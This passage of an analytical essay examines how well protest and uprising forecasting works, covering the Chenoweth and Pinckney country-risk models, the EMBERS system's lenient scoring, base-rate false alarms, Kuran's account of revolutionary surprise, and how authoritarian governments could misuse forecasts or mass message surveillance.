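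Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in Homeland Security Newswire that people's privacy should not depend on private negotiations between a company and the military. He supports Anthropic's right to refuse, but wants Congress to restrict surveillance by law. A law would bind every supplier, so an agency could not escape the limits by switching companies. But someone still has to notice when an agency breaks the law, and the analysts and engineers whose jobs AI may take over are often best placed to do so.

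## Forecasting protest: what has been predicted and what has been missed

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict unrest and stop it early. So far, forecasters have mostly ranked countries by their risk of an uprising and predicted the town and week of a protest. Rulers and protesters would probably most like to know which small protests will grow into mass movements, but nobody appears to have published accuracy scores for a system that predicts this.

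### Ranking countries by risk

In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2017) compared four kinds of explanation: grievances, modernisation, the resources people have for organising, and political opportunity. They built a statistical model of each and tested how well it identified uprisings in data it had not seen. The political opportunity model did best. They then combined the strongest measurements from all four to forecast uprisings in 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They took this as a reason to put more emphasis on people's choices and less on background conditions.

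Researchers can score such a model by comparing pairs of cases, one a country and year with an uprising and the other a country and year without, and counting how often the model gives the higher risk to the one with the uprising. Random guessing would score 50%. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022) put the best score from the earlier study at about 75% and reached 82.9% with newer methods.

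Researchers trained eight algorithms, and five combinations of them, on data from 1995 to 2008 and tested them on the next few years. The data included slow-changing facts, such as population and religious divisions, and yearly counts of political events in the news. To count as an uprising, an event had to involve at least 1,000 people, last at least a week and publicly demand fundamental political change. Only 6% of the country-years had a mainly unarmed uprising. The best score for armed conflict was 97.8%.

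The 82.9% is probably slightly too high, because it is the best result from many versions of the model scored on the same test years. The model also had to identify every year with an uprising, including years when one was already under way, which is easier than predicting when one will start.

The test years included 2011, the year of the Arab Spring. All six countries in this table had a mainly unarmed uprising that year, according to the data the researchers used.

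| Country | Forecast probability of an unarmed uprising in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Morocco | 97.5% |
| Egypt | 50.7% |
| Tunisia | 0.3% |
| Bahrain | 0.2% |
| Jordan | 0.1% |
| Syria | 0% |

The forecast probabilities for the 17 countries covered in the region add up to about 1.6 expected uprisings, but seven occurred. One reason may be that the model used 2010 data to forecast 2011 and treated each country separately. It could not account for the effect on Egyptians of seeing Tunisia's president fall in January.

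### Naming the town and the week

EMBERS, a system that Virginia Tech and its partners built, began forecasting protests in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. It emailed about 40 warnings a day to its funder, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Each warning gave the date and city of a protest, who would take part and why. MITRE, an independent organisation, checked the warnings against protests its analysts had catalogued from newspapers. This test was harder than most because the team could not adjust a forecast after seeing the result.

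EMBERS combined five models. One searched for announcements, such as a news report giving a future date for a strike. Another detected new topics of complaint on Twitter, such as a shortage of toilet paper in Venezuela in 2014. A third assumed that recent patterns would continue.

The results below come from *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016). Precision is the share of warnings that matched a real protest, and recall is the share of real protests that matched a warning. Quality measures how many of a warning's details were right.

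| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |

The precision and recall figures are less impressive than they look, because a warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. Suppose EMBERS predicted that teachers would protest about wages in São Paulo on Monday, and on Thursday farmers protested about fuel prices in Recife, more than 2,000 kilometres away. If neither the warning nor the protest had a better match, the warning could count as correct. Its quality score would be only about 1.2 out of 4 (0.57 for the date, 0.33 for the country and 0.33 for predicting unrest at all).

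The results by country suggest that this leniency mattered. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reported that either precision or recall was 100% in seven of the ten countries. In Brazil, for example, recall was 100% and precision 45%. We would expect this if nearly any warning could match nearly any protest in the same country. With more than twice as many warnings as protests, every protest would then be matched and over half the warnings would be left over.

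The lead times also overstate how early EMBERS's warnings came, because they are counted to the day a newspaper reported the protest. A warning sent after the crowd had gathered could still count as early.

A more informative comparison is with a simple model that projected the protest rate of the previous three months, which EMBERS outperformed. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher for quality, or about 1.0 higher when the predicted and actual places had to be within 300 kilometres of each other. In 2013 it also made almost twice as many forecasts that were right in every detail.

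Much of what it added came from organisers' own announcements. Some groups publicise a protest weeks ahead, so lead time was the easiest target. When the team removed social media from the system, recall fell by a third, but the average lead time rose by 30% because calls to protest often appeared in the traditional media. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026) describes a study of Twitter during the Egyptian uprising with a similar result. Posts that explicitly anticipated a protest helped to predict one, but the general volume of political discussion did not.

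### Why rare protests produce false alarms

Forecasting was also easier for EMBERS because Latin America had hundreds of protests a month. Rare events are much harder to forecast. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of 10,000 town-weeks (one town in one week) see a major protest. A system correctly predicts 90% of the protests and wrongly flags 5% of the other town-weeks. It gives 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so a town that receives a warning has less than a 2% chance of a major protest that week.

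The system still classifies about 95% of the town-weeks correctly. But a system that never gave a warning would classify about 99.9% of them correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here. If 1,000 of the 10,000 town-weeks had protests, the same system would give 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its warnings would be correct.

Uprisings that threaten a government are very rare. Albrecht (2020), in *Revolutionary Mass Uprisings in Authoritarian Regimes*, counted 79 in 165 autocracies since 1945, or about one a year worldwide. A forecasting system therefore has very few examples to learn from.

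### Which small protests will grow

In June 2013 a rise in Brazilian bus fares from 3 reais to 3.20 set off protests that millions of people joined. EMBERS missed the start, as Muthiah and colleagues acknowledged, but it forecast much of the later growth and spread, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues presented the case as a success. About 68% of the system's warnings in this period came from the model that looked for announcements, so it was mostly following a movement that people were already organising in public.

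EMBERS also failed to predict the size of later protests. It forecast a nationwide protest in Mexico on 1 December 2014 but missed the individual cities and the scale. Protesters had been writing the date as the hashtag #1Dmx, which the software could not read. In March 2015, about a million Brazilians demanded the president's removal, and EMBERS detected the start of the protests but not their sudden growth. The team had recently adapted a Spanish date-reading tool for Portuguese, and the adapted version worked badly.

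Today's language models would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they might not have predicted that a 20-centavo price rise would bring millions onto the streets when many other price rises had not. Muthiah and colleagues thought that forecasting spontaneous protests required knowing both the underlying tensions and which events would act as triggers. In China, the Urumqi fire triggered protests, but the Guizhou bus crash two months earlier had not.

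The team also tested EMBERS on periods when protests were unusually frequent compared with the previous three months, and it found more of them than the simple model did. But the list included both June and July 2013 in Brazil and both February and March 2014 in Venezuela, so a system could do well on it by following a movement that had already started.

Recent research has turned to language models but has not yet addressed this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compares models' forecasts from training alone with their forecasts when given outside information. It covers violent conflict, which Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari found much easier to predict than unarmed uprisings. Such tests need events that happened after the model was trained, because a model may remember events it has read about.

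*From Seasonality to Semantics* tests a system for forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia. It reports that newer systems tend to use statistics to model regular patterns and language processing to model the rest, and that research has favoured English-speaking places and events with international coverage. Bolivia is a useful addition, but conflict recurs often there, so good results would not show that the method can predict a first uprising.

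### Why participants are surprised too

Kuran argued that revolutions surprise even the people who make them, because each person knows only their own private views and perhaps those of relatives and close friends. In a talk in Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would not live to see Russia's revolution, but the tsar fell within weeks. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled Iran, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired in April. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran made the same argument about Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

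Coincidence also played a part in the Russian Revolution. On 23 February 1917, many residents of Petrograd, then the capital, were queuing for food because of a rumoured shortage. Employers had locked 20,000 workers out of an industrial complex, off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. The tsar's usual regiments were at the front, and their inexperienced replacements lost cohesion when they met the crowds. Even someone who knew what every Russian thought of the tsar would have had to foresee all these events to predict the revolution.

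Grievances are also a poor guide to timing. Kuran cites a finding that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was uncorrelated with how discontented people were. He also thought that the French and Iranian revolutions began largely because the governments had become less repressive, a change people welcomed. A forecast based on grievances could therefore show the risk falling when it was actually rising.

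After a revolution, people have reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old rulers. A forecaster who relies on their accounts can therefore overestimate how visible the discontent was beforehand.

Uprisings don't always come as a complete surprise, though. By the mid-1980s some specialists were forecasting popular upheavals in Eastern Europe, but they usually assumed that the communist governments would use violence to survive. They were right about the discontent but didn't foresee the rulers' restraint, which in Leipzig in October 1989 mattered as much as the size of the crowd.

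### Whether reading private messages would help

If hidden preferences cause the surprise, an authority that could read everyone's private messages might be surprised less often. Kuran's comments in an interview with Persuasion support this. He said that if people's preferences were "written on their foreheads", it would be easy to see that they were about to topple the tsar.

Sunstein (2019) is more sceptical, arguing in *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade* that even someone who could observe every preference and threshold would find it essentially impossible to foresee a revolution, because nobody can anticipate how people will influence each other. In *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, Kurzman makes the related argument that people in Iran in 1979 acted largely on their best guesses about what others would do, and that these guesses could change quickly in ways neither they nor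 observers could predict.

Sunstein's argument seems stronger to me on when a revolution will happen than on whether one is possible. Thresholds change with events, so an authority reading a man's messages in October can't learn what he will risk after a fire in November kills people in flats like his. He may not know himself. But in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, large groups with suitable thresholds reached full participation quite reliably despite small individual errors. An authority that knew roughly how thresholds were spread might therefore learn that a revolt was possible, but not when it would come.

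People also stop writing candidly once they know someone is reading their messages. An authority can keep its access secret for a while, but it reveals that access if it arrests people for things they wrote only to a friend. It therefore has to choose between acting on what it reads and continuing to read candid messages.

Mass access to messages would therefore probably weaken Kuran's argument without refuting it. It would be most useful for predicting planned protests, because somebody has to tell the others where and when to meet, and much less useful for predicting unplanned crowds like the one in Petrograd.

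### Who can use a forecast

Base rates are the most useful results for assessing whether a government could entrench its control. Uprisings are too rare to be relied on to remove a government. But a low forecast does not show that a government is secure, since the model put the chance of an uprising in Tunisia at 0.3% in the year its president fell.

If there is much less protest than a model predicts, repression may be working. However, the models are not accurate enough for a small gap to mean much, and a fall in reported protests may reflect censorship, as Freedom House believes is the case with its recent figures for China. A system trained on news reports would have the same problem.

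Muthiah and colleagues saw benefits in forecasting protests for both governments and citizens. Protesting takes time and effort, so it shows what people care about better than a poll does. A government that knew a protest was coming could deal with the grievance before it began. They even suggested that forecasts might give some dictators credible information about what citizens want, and so encourage them to negotiate a transition.

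But a government can also use the warning to detain the organisers. Muthiah and colleagues accepted that democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse such systems, but argued that the safeguard was transparent and accountable democracy, not a ban on the science. That safeguard offers little protection to people under a dictatorship.

Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari asked whether a dictator could use their forecasts to crush an opposition before it rose. They thought the concern did not yet directly apply, because their model does not identify causes or recommend policies. But a ruler can send in the police without knowing the cause of an uprising. A better reason for reassurance is that a yearly forecast for a whole country doesn't show whom to arrest or where.

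Forecasts for a particular town and week are more dangerous, but police often don't need them. Moscow police detained people on public holidays whether or not anyone had planned a protest. In Delhi, the opposition had announced its October gathering, so police knew when to expect it.

The harm from false alarms also depends on who acts on them. In the hypothetical example, an aid agency that sent staff to all 509 flagged towns would soon run out of money. An authority that detained a few known activists in each town might not mind that about 500 of the warnings were wrong, since the errors would do it little harm. It might not even discover the errors, because it could credit the arrests if no protest followed.
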